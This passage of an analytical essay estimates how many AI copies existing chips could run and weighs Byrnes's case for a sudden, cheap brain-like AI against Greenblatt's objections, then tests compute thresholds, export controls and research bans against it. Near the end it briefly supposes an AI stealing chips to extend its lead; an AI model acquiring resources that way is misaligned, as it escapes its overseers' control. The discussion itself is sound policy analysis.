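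The formula assumes that chips work as efficiently when they generate text as they do in training. It also assumes short contexts and no long hidden reasoning. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| What changes | Copies on the training cluster |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,040,000 |
| Chips do a third as much arithmetic per second when generating text | 350,000 |
| Reinforcement learning doubles the training compute, and so the size of the cluster | 2,100,000 |
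| A copy needs 100,000 tokens for an hour of human work | 375,000 |
| A copy needs 1 million tokens for an hour of human work | 37,500 |
| Each copy has a context of 32,000 tokens, stored as in DeepSeek's first model | At most 45,000 |

The two rows on reasoning use Epoch AI's figures for GPT-5 on METR's software tasks. The model typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, so it would have to generate 28 to 280 tokens a second to finish in the same time.

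Storage limits the number of copies in the last row. An H100 can hold only about six contexts of 12.4 GB each, even with no space set aside for the weights. With V4.1-Flash's compressed storage, the same context takes up 28 MB, so all 150 copies fit easily. A better form of attention can therefore raise the number of copies more than twentyfold, even when it barely changes the arithmetic per token.

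*Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) describes the same limit in practice. Chips that generate text can fall well short of their top speed in both arithmetic and reading from memory because they have no room for more conversations. Agents are especially demanding because they keep returning to text they have already read. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, this text is stored for reuse and makes up more than 85 per cent of the tokens that agents use, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*.

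### How many years of running does training cost?

To compare designs, one can divide the compute used for training by the compute one copy uses in a year. For the language model above, training takes as much compute as running one copy for 3*D*/*r* = 9×10¹² seconds, or 285,000 years.

The ratio of training computation to running computation is far lower for people. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes points out that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times as much brain computation as a year of that engineer's work.

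| System | Training compute, in years of running one copy | Copies on the cluster after 100 days of training |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's AI | 317 million | 1.2 billion |
| Language model trained on 30 trillion tokens | 285,000 | 1.04 million |
| Learner with the brain's ratio | 20 | 73 |

Karnofsky's ratio is much higher than the language model's because he combined a very large training run with a system that needs little compute to operate. At 10 tokens a second, a language model that uses 10¹⁴ FLOP/s has 5 trillion active parameters. Training it with 10³⁰ FLOP would take 3.3×10¹⁶ tokens, more than 700 times as many as V4.1-Flash had. With the usual 20 tokens per parameter, training would take only 3×10²⁷ FLOP, and the ratio would fall to about 950,000 years. His several hundred million copies therefore depend on a system that needs far more training for its size than language models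 usually get.

If AGI has the brain's ratio of training compute to running compute, a cluster that trains one in 100 days can run only 73 copies at once afterwards. Even that requires the AGI to learn 73 times faster than a person does. If it has to learn from people and physical objects at their own pace, training takes 20 years, and the cluster that trained it can run only one copy.

However, the training cluster might be as small as 73 gaming cards drawing 33 kilowatts, if each copy needs only one card, as Byrnes thinks likely. The trained learner is a file, so its developer could load it onto any other suitable chips it can buy or rent. The number of copies would then be limited by the world's stock of chips and would have little to do with the size of the training cluster.

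### Filling the world's chips with brain-like learners

At the beginning of 2026, the world had AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). OpenAI's fleet is a useful guide to how much power such chips use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that the fleet had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and ran on 1.9 gigawatts, or about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

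An H100 does about 12 times as much arithmetic per second as an RTX 4090 gaming card, but has only 3.3 times the memory and reads from it 3.4 times as fast. How many gaming cards one H100 can replace therefore depends on which of these the learner needs most. The table assumes that other AI chips have the same ratio of memory to arithmetic speed as the H100.

| What each copy needs | Copies on 15 million H100-equivalents | Power per copy |
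|---|---|---|
| A gaming card's arithmetic | 180 million | 93 watts |
| A gaming card's memory | 50 million | 340 watts |
| A thousandth share of 1,000 chips (identical copies) | 15 million | 1.1 kilowatts |
| 1,000 chips to itself | 15,000 | 1.1 megawatts |

The last two rows use Cannell's estimate of 1,000 GPUs for 1,000 copies of a brain-sized network. If a single copy used all 1,000 GPUs, at $3 an hour each, it would cost $26 million a year to run and about $530 million to train. Such a learner could exist, but it would be too expensive to mass-produce for office work.

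Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. At that rate, the January total would reach about 37 million H100-equivalents by October 2026, and each count in the table would be about two and a half times as high. Real gaming cards would add to the first two rows, but Byrnes gives only one sales figure for them, 130,000 RTX 4090s, from early 2023.

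No single developer has all these chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. The chips OpenAI had at the end of that year could have run about 20 million learners at the rate in the table's top row, but only 1,700 at the rate in the bottom row.

### When copies stop being identical

Copies that keep learning can't share one set of weights, so each needs enough memory for a set of its own.

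Suppose the language model with 100 billion active parameters has no other parameters and takes up 100 gigabytes. The cluster's 7,000 chips hold about 560 terabytes, enough for 5,600 separate copies, compared with a million identical ones. A mixture-of-experts model with the same number of active parameters but 1.6 trillion in total would need 1.6 terabytes per copy, so only about 350 would fit. With Google's factor of 1.72 for the rest of the data centre, the power per copy would rise from 8 watts for identical copies to 1.5 kilowatts for separate copies of the first model and 24 kilowatts for separate copies of the mixture-of-experts model. Today's training methods also store extra numbers for every weight while the network learns, which would further reduce the number of copies that fit.

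The loss is smaller if most of the weights stay the same and each copy adds only a few of its own, as with Doc-to-LoRA. If each copy had 1 GB of its own and every group of eight chips shared the common 100 GB, the cluster could hold about 470,000 copies. Nobody knows whether such small additions could store years of new skills. A learner that runs alone on one gaming card loses nothing when its weights change, because it wasn't sharing them with other copies. Continual learning therefore limits mass production most if AGI is large.

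Each copy also learns different things, and a developer could train a shared model on the records of all the copies. Epoch AI suggests that pooling experience this way could let AI systems accumulate knowledge much faster than people, who have to teach one another what they learn.

Pooling takes a lot of computation, though. Training on a token takes three times as much arithmetic as writing it, so a cluster needs three weeks to train on what its copies write in one week. To train on everything as fast as the copies write it, a developer would have to use three quarters of the chips for training, which leaves 260,000 copies at work instead of a million. Training on a selected tenth of the records would take only 23 per cent of the chips. But a person or program would have to select the useful tenth, and Byrnes's worry about models absorbing their own mistakes still applies to the selected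 records.

### Estimates from actual hardware

Epoch AI has estimated how many digital workers OpenAI could deploy with the hardware it had in 2025. The estimate starts from 480,000 H100-equivalents available for inference, which together can perform about 10²⁵ FLOP a day, and from a guess that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. Together with usage statistics, these figures suggest about 19 trillion tokens a day. If a person thinks through 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, that is the work of 80 million people. If GPT-5 needs as many tokens as it used on METR's tasks, the total falls to the work of 2.4 to 24 million people.

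Epoch AI's combined estimate is 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. It covers only tasks that the model can already do. Dividing the same compute by 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, gives about 100,000 workers. On these assumptions, treating an AI as an artificial brain gives a lower estimate than treating it as a language model. If the brain's work took only 10¹³ FLOP/s, the same calculation would give about 10 million workers, more than Epoch AI's estimate.

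Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, summarise a newer Epoch AI study of chips made from 2025 to 2027. Epoch AI used the expected supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, to estimate how many Nvidia GB300 chips or equivalents manufacturers could build, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run. The estimates range from 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents running at once. Running around the clock, these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, 11 to 58 times as many. The frontier models and DeepSeek V4 Pro are all transformers, so the choice of language model alone changes the count more than tenfold.

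These are forecasts of capacity, and data centres may not be ready for all the chips in time. Companies' token counts measure actual use, but they are hard to convert into workers. Google processed 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, or about 1.2 billion a second, according to TechRadar's *Future generations of AI systems will continue to accelerate* (2026). That total may include text its models only read. At 10 tokens a second per copy, it would equal about 120 million copies. Excluding stored text would reduce this to 18 million if such text made up 85 per cent of the total, as it does for agents on OpenRouter.

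AA-AgentPerf, a new benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, directly measures how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed by replaying recorded programming sessions. Nvidia reports that its GB300 system served up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as its older H200 when both ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This figure is Nvidia's best case for its own product and applies to one required speed.

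### How fast can the number grow?

Copying the weights takes little time, but making the chips that run them is slow. Once every available chip is in use, running another copy requires new chips or more efficient software.

The scarcest parts are high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* finds that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90 per cent of the world's supply of both in 2025. A new company with a better design would have to outbid them or rent from their customers. Tom's Hardware reports that the memory maker Micron expects memory shortages to get worse in 2027 and 2028.

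Counting FLOP/s can understate how quickly capacity grows. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes an index that also includes memory and communication between chips. By this measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). The difference comes mainly from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the GB300. In the index's model, one GB300 can do the work of eight H200s for agents with contexts of 262,000 tokens.

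*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT, adds two reasons for caution. When Epoch AI checked the index with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved only about half the predicted output, and Nvidia's next generation should improve performance about 2.2-fold, much less than the previous eightfold gain. The index also describes how well chips run transformers with long contexts, so chips would rank differently for a design with a small, fixed memory.

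Demand may limit the number of copies before chip supply does. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the projected hardware served paying customers at current prices, AI companies would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. By comparison, leading developers' revenue will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it keeps growing fivefold annually. However, current prices are unlikely to last. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of performance has been falling by about 47 per cent a quarter.

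### Do more copies mean more ability?

A million copies can answer a million customers at once, because the requests are largely unrelated. Copies can also make repeated attempts at one problem. If each attempt had an independent 50 per cent chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 99.9 per cent of the time. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the actual chance would be lower. If a computer can't reliably check the answers, someone also has to find the good one among the bad.

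Research is harder to divide. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) observes that two factories make twice as many goods as one, while two research teams that reach the same result have produced only one result. Some steps also have to wait for others. An engineer must test one version of a robot before improving it, and adding engineers doesn't remove that wait. Trammell adds that even if every copy of a model were as clever as Einstein, a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

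Copies have advantages over people because they can start with the same knowledge, exchange code and experiment logs, and join a project without years of education. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together, after which the limit would rise only as coordination methods improve. He also expects continual learning and fine-tuning to make the copies more diverse. The resulting differences in their weights make copies more expensive to run, but might also make a large group of them more useful.

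AI researchers also need chips for their experiments, and those chips can't run copies at the same time. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines this with a standard economic formula. If compute and researchers have equal weight, the pace of progress is

(½*K*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*),

where *K* is compute and *L* the number of researchers, each measured relative to today. With *ρ* = −0.2 and compute held fixed, a thousand times more researchers speed up progress by a factor of 10, and a million times more by a factor of 24. Even an infinite number would reach only 32, close to the limit of about 30 that Forethought gives. The result depends heavily on *ρ*, and economists have had no chance to measure it for AI researchers in such numbers.

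All these calculations assume that the AI does its work well enough to be worth copying. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported a test of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. More copies could finish more of the work that these models already do well, but they would not add an ability that every copy lacks.

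## Would a cheaper design arrive suddenly, and would limits on compute still work?

If language models never become fully general, AGI will need a different design. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes explains why he expects that design to need little computing power and to arrive with almost no warning. "Foom" is old slang for an AI becoming vastly more capable within weeks or months. Byrnes expects the new design to reach superintelligence, figuring things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. If he is right, limits on large computing clusters would restrain language models but not their replacement.

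### From the cortex to superintelligence

Byrnes claims that human intelligence rests on a fairly simple learning method that nobody has discovered. He points to the cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, which he describes as a nearly uniform sheet of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. People invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design they had on the African savannah, and the plan for that design fits into a small genome. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do. Byrnes argues that if one of these theories were correct and complete, somebody could turn it into a program with the abilities of a real cortex, but nobody has done so.

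Training GPT-4 took about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, mostly in 2022. Byrnes expects training the new design from random weights to take about 2×10²² FLOP, a thousandth as much. Once the design does anything that looks like a step towards AGI, he thinks 0 to 30 person-years of research will take it to superintelligence. By his reading, the AI 2027 scenario allows millions of person-years for the same transition. He expects the transition to take two years at most, and perhaps no time at all, because a single training run might pass both points.

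| Claim | Support in the essay |
|---|---|
| A simple core of intelligence exists and nobody has found it | Argued from the cortex and the genome |
| Language models will never acquire it | Asserted; he argues for it elsewhere |
| Training takes a thousandth of GPT-4's compute | Asserted; he refers to his essay on hardware |
| 0 to 30 person-years lead from the first impressive results to superintelligence | Argued, though the number is a guess |
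| Existing chips could run hundreds of millions of copies at human speed | Stated as an expectation |

Byrnes's claim about training compute matters most for policy, but he writes that he won't defend it in that piece. Carlsmith's central estimate implies 30 times as much compute as Byrnes claims, or 6×10²³ FLOP for 20 years of brain activity.

His numbers also aren't quite consistent. He expects researchers to finish a training run in a couple of weeks using about ten H100s. At 30 per cent of peak speed, ten H100s would take 77 days to perform 2×10²² FLOP, and finishing in two weeks would take 55. But this hardly weakens his conclusion about regulation, since renting ten H100s for 77 days would cost only about $55,000.

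### Why would so little research remain?

Byrnes's figure of 0 to 30 person-years depends on how the new system would learn. A brain-like learner would have to build its understanding from scratch, as the self-taught program AlphaZero did with board games, whereas a language model starts by imitating text. Byrnes thinks any obstacle that could stop such a learner short of superintelligence would have stopped it earlier, before it could use language or do useful research, so the hard problems would already be solved by the time it impressed anyone.

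He adds that progress would be slow only if some bottleneck let a system do impressive work but kept it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't think of one. If researchers got stuck, they could draw on some 100,000 papers about the details of the brain, which would become much more useful once somebody understood in outline how the brain works.

One commenter argued that the brain may combine 20 separate innovations, because evolution improves brains by small steps, each of which has to be useful by itself. Researchers who had found only a few of them might have an AGI that was extremely expensive, or no more capable than an unskilled worker. Another participant answered that steam engines also developed step by step, but a copy of a modern one, built piece by piece, may not run until the last piece is in place. Byrnes replied that a system with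 pieces missing would do nothing that language models can't already do, so it wouldn't yet count as impressive. This makes his claim harder to refute, because it covers only the period after a new design overtakes language models, which keep improving.

### Greenblatt's case for slower change

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied in the comments that a simple idea can still take years to work well. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet that core took many years of research to develop. He thinks early versions of a brain-like design would be inefficient, perhaps needing 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts. They would therefore first become useful on very large clusters. He expects that somebody with one of those clusters would have automated large parts of AI research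 more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

He also expects developers to combine the new method with imitation. Unlike a person, a machine could learn from 10²⁶ FLOP of training on the best human writing, and it would then become useful earlier and improve more gradually.

Byrnes doubts that imitation would help. In his example, Alice asks Bob what he means when she doesn't understand him, and a module that made her repeat his words in similar situations would get in the way of her learning. Greenblatt answered that language models do more than repeat, since training on random programming projects makes them better in many other contexts. For him, the important question is whether developers can find some use for human data. They have strong commercial reasons to try, but nobody can test whether it would help a design that doesn't exist yet.

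Greenblatt estimates that in Go, each tenfold increase in compute raised AlphaZero's strength by two to four standard deviations of human skill. Going from a skilled player (two standard deviations above the median) to a strongly superhuman one (7.5 above) would then take 30 to 300 times more compute. For AI systems that are about to match top human experts, he expects only 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. At that rate, the same improvement would take almost 40,000 times more compute.

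Whether such a climb is slow depends on how many chips the developer needs at the start. A developer who matched a skilled person using ten H100s would need 400,000 for the whole climb, and OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A developer who needed 400,000 just to match a skilled person would have to wait for chips that don't exist yet. Greenblatt's and Byrnes's forecasts therefore differ mainly because they disagree about how inefficient the first good version will be.

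### Would someone have found it already?

Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this question in 2021, before today's language models, in an online discussion of Christiano's essay on how fast AI would take off. Christiano expected gradual change, in which world output would double over four years before it first doubled within one. Byrnes associates him with the objection that if a far more powerful kind of AI were possible, somebody would have found it, because the rewards are so large.

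Byrnes concedes that people rarely overlook highly profitable inventions for long. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat that appeared in 2025. These are weak comparisons, since nobody had spent billions of dollars trying to improve suitcases. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, is a better one. It remains unproved despite a long-standing million-dollar prize, and the eventual proof might still be short. Greenblatt thinks a better version of the objection is that, even if nobody has found the new paradigm, people will find a weak form of it before the complete one.

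In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes looked to the history of language models for evidence of how quickly a new paradigm would mature. It should mature quickly if researchers normally come close to the best version of a method soon after discovering it, and slowly if they need thousands of person-years to collect many small gains. He estimates that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten since 2018.

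Byrnes checked this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Nanochat costs $73 to train, whereas GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. He roughly divides the 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from software tuned to the hardware. The algorithms and software together account for a factor of 12.5 over seven years. He thinks a brain-like design would improve faster, because it wouldn't depend on collections of text and because cheap training runs would allow quick experiments. He added this argument to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026.

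If a brain-like design began 12.5 times less efficient than its mature form, its first version would need 2.5×10²³ FLOP, still far less than GPT-4 used. But Byrnes calls the analogy weak evidence, and the breakdown is his guess. He also left the transformer out of his count, although it gave by far the largest gain.

The progress of language models hasn't changed his forecast. In a February 2026 interview with Liron Shapira on the podcast Doom Debates, he admitted that what they can now do would probably have surprised him, though he had never made a firm prediction.

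### How long until a new paradigm, and who would find it?

Byrnes guesses that superintelligence is 5 to 25 years away. A commenter was more reassured, arguing that if language models aren't enough, there is no strong reason to expect anything better within ten years, since neuroscientists have long looked for the brain's method without success. Another participant replied that researchers have only recently been able to afford experiments on the computational scale of a human lifetime, which he estimated at about 3×10²³ FLOP and roughly $200,000. He gave a 20 per cent chance of AGI within a decade even if progress in language models stalled.

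Scott Alexander reaches a similar conclusion in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted *t* years should last about *t* more. In its usual form, the chance of waiting longer than another *x* years is *t*/(*t* + *x*). The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for an equally important advance is nine years, with a 25 per cent chance that it comes within three. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years, with a 25 per cent chance that it comes within about five.

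The rule is a way of reasoning with almost no information. It can't show that the next advance of that size would be enough for AGI, but it undermines the claim that AGI must be far away if it needs a new paradigm.

Alexander doesn't expect a sudden jump, however. Large developers have little reason to risk a new paradigm while language models keep improving with scale. If those improvements stopped, he expects a few months of confusion while developers try existing ideas, and then progress at the old rate. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, mostly because developers had to scale up, and they wouldn't have to do that again.

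Language models might also find the next design themselves. Byrnes predicts that they will help only as earlier research tools did, but says he doesn't much care if he is wrong, because his concern is what happens after the discovery. Whether he is wrong does matter for containment, because agents that could invent the next design would have to be much better researchers than those that failed to satisfy the NeurIPS authors, and their owners would probably have trained them on large clusters. Limits on such clusters could then delay the discovery, even if the new design needed few chips.

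Large laboratories would also have an advantage if the new method's benefits, like the transformer's, appeared mainly at large scale. Byrnes's scenario instead requires a method that already works far better than language models on a few chips.

### Chips already waiting

A compute overhang is a stock of existing chips that could immediately run a newly discovered, more efficient method. Companies have already built up a large one for language models. Running at 30 per cent of peak speed, the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could perform 4.4×10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, about 220,000 times what Byrnes thinks a training run using such a method would take. Developers could therefore train larger versions or run many copies without first building data centres.

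A pause in training doesn't shrink the overhang if factories keep making chips. At its recent growth rate of 3.3 times a year, the world's stock of chips would grow 36-fold during a three-year pause. Limiting chip production would slow that growth, but it would also affect everyone who uses chips for something else.

The overhang is much smaller if the new design suits hardware other than GPUs. One reader asked Byrnes why GPUs should remain useful for an architecture very different from deep learning. If Cannell is right that holding a brain-sized network takes about 1,000 GPUs, the same chips could run far fewer separate learners than Byrnes expects.

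Byrnes thinks a developer could still slow things down on purpose, but only if it had a long lead and kept the algorithm very secret. It could then use its lead to run safety tests. He expects this to add months at most.

### What the legal thresholds assume

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a total that includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Neither law limits the size of a training run.

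Both laws use compute as a sign of ability because a regulator can check it before anyone has tested the model. The table shows what it takes to reach each limit in 100 days, using H100s at 30 per cent of peak speed and $3 an hour, and what the same ability would take after a thousandfold saving. The last row shows the limit in a proposed ban.

| Limit | Chips and rent today | After a thousandfold saving |
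|---|---|---|
| California, 10²⁶ | 39,000 chips, $280 million | 39 chips, $280,000 |
| European Union, 10²⁵ | 3,900 chips, $28 million | 4 chips, $28,000 |
| Draft agreement from MIRI, 10²⁴ | 390 chips, $2.8 million | 1 chip for 39 days, $2,800 |

To keep covering models with the same abilities, lawmakers would have to lower the two legal thresholds to 10²² and 10²³ FLOP. The lower thresholds would also cover many harmless models built by the old methods. Byrnes estimates that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence from scratch once the method is known.

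The European Commission can change its threshold as algorithms improve. It can also designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or number of users, but only if it knows the model exists. The Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the market, and Byrnes doubts that anyone would release the new kind of AI before it became superintelligent. California reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a small research group wouldn't earn that much.

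Safety tests also become unreliable if the system keeps learning after the training run that regulators counted. Byrnes points out that the system might fail to understand something during an evaluation and work it out afterwards.

These thresholds would work better in Greenblatt's scenario. A first version that needed 1,000 human lifetimes of computation would take 6×10²⁶ FLOP at Carlsmith's central estimate, which exceeds both thresholds. The first version would cross the European threshold if it needed more than 500 times Byrnes's figure, and the Californian one if it needed more than 5,000 times that figure.

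### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The main test in the 2023 version of the rules multiplies a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. A chip that scores 4,800 or more is restricted, and an H100 scores about 15,800. The RTX 4090 is slightly over the limit, so Nvidia made a version for China with 11 per cent fewer cores. Later rules also cover high-bandwidth memory. In January 2026, the government began to consider, case by case, licences for chips up to about the level of the H200.

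The controls are based on the assumption that advanced AI needs many fast chips with fast memory. If a new design cut the compute needed a thousandfold, a country with a few dozen smuggled, rented or older chips could train a system that now takes tens of thousands. The controls would no longer prevent such a country from training advanced AI, but they would still limit how many copies it could run, because a country with a tenth of its rival's chips could run about a tenth as many.

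Different hardware could undermine even that. Neuromorphic chips, for example, might run a brain-like design well and still score low on a test designed for GPUs. But if the design needed an enormous amount of fast memory, the restrictions on memory would matter more than they do now.

### Restricting research on algorithms

Some proposals would therefore restrict algorithms as well as chips. MIRI's technical governance team has drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. According to Forethought, the draft assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall a thousandfold in a little over six years, even without a new paradigm. For this reason, the draft would also prohibit research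 that makes AI more efficient, which it calls "controversial and normally a bad idea" but necessary in this case.

Forethought thinks the case for such a ban is weaker than it looks. If most past gains depended on growing scale, progress would slow once a limit stopped training runs from growing, and the limit alone would last longer than the draft assumes. Progress would be harder to slow under a plan called AI 2040, which aims to slow algorithmic progress while letting training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035, because good ideas become hard to miss at that scale. Forethought gives the example of a world that never discovered the transformer. In that world, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by a factor of about 100 in 2026, so somebody would notice it.

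This reasoning covers methods that resemble past ones, but it doesn't help against a design that already works on ten chips. The draft would also require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, but Byrnes's ten chips would fall below that threshold.

Byrnes considers a research ban too unlikely to be worth discussing. The work he fears is researchers experimenting with small models and publishing their papers and code online. He can't imagine governments guarding papers on toy models the way they guard nuclear secrets. He recalls that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, but the restrictions failed to stop it from spreading and a court found them unconstitutional.

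He also worries that the campaign against language models helps researchers who want to replace them. These researchers can present themselves as allies, and many already describe their work as making AI more controllable or robust. A volunteer for the campaign group PauseAI replied that the group opposes more capable AI whatever its design. That may be true of the group's message, but laws with thresholds set in FLOP could miss a capable design that needs less compute.

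### Would the larger actor still have the stronger system?

Large developers would benefit from a thousandfold saving too. If ability keeps rising with compute, a company with 220,000 times more compute should build a stronger system than a group that can afford only one small training run. Greenblatt guesses that each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.2 standard deviations of ability. At that rate, the company would be about six standard deviations ahead, roughly the distance between an average person and the most able person alive. Applying the guess across five orders of magnitude makes the size of the lead very uncertain, but some advantage seems likely.

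The company benefits only if it knows the method and has time to use it. If a small group kept its discovery secret for a few months, it could finish its training run before anyone else began. Byrnes expects a first mover to extend its lead, because an AI that steals some chips can use them to get more. Christiano has suggested that earlier, well-behaved AI systems could remove opportunities to steal chips in advance, for instance by securing vulnerable computers. Byrnes thinks a much more capable system would find opportunities the earlier ones had missed.

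A stronger system does not prevent every kind of harm, either. It could win a competition for customers or find security flaws first, but it might not stop a weaker system from helping someone make a biological weapon. The larger actor also has to control its own system, which would be more dangerous than the weaker one if it went wrong.

Compute limits can weaken this kind of defence. If everyone had to stay below 10²⁴ FLOP, the largest developer could use only 50 times the compute Byrnes thinks a small group would need, and its lead would shrink from about six standard deviations to two. A government that relied on that developer for protection would have to exempt it from the limit.
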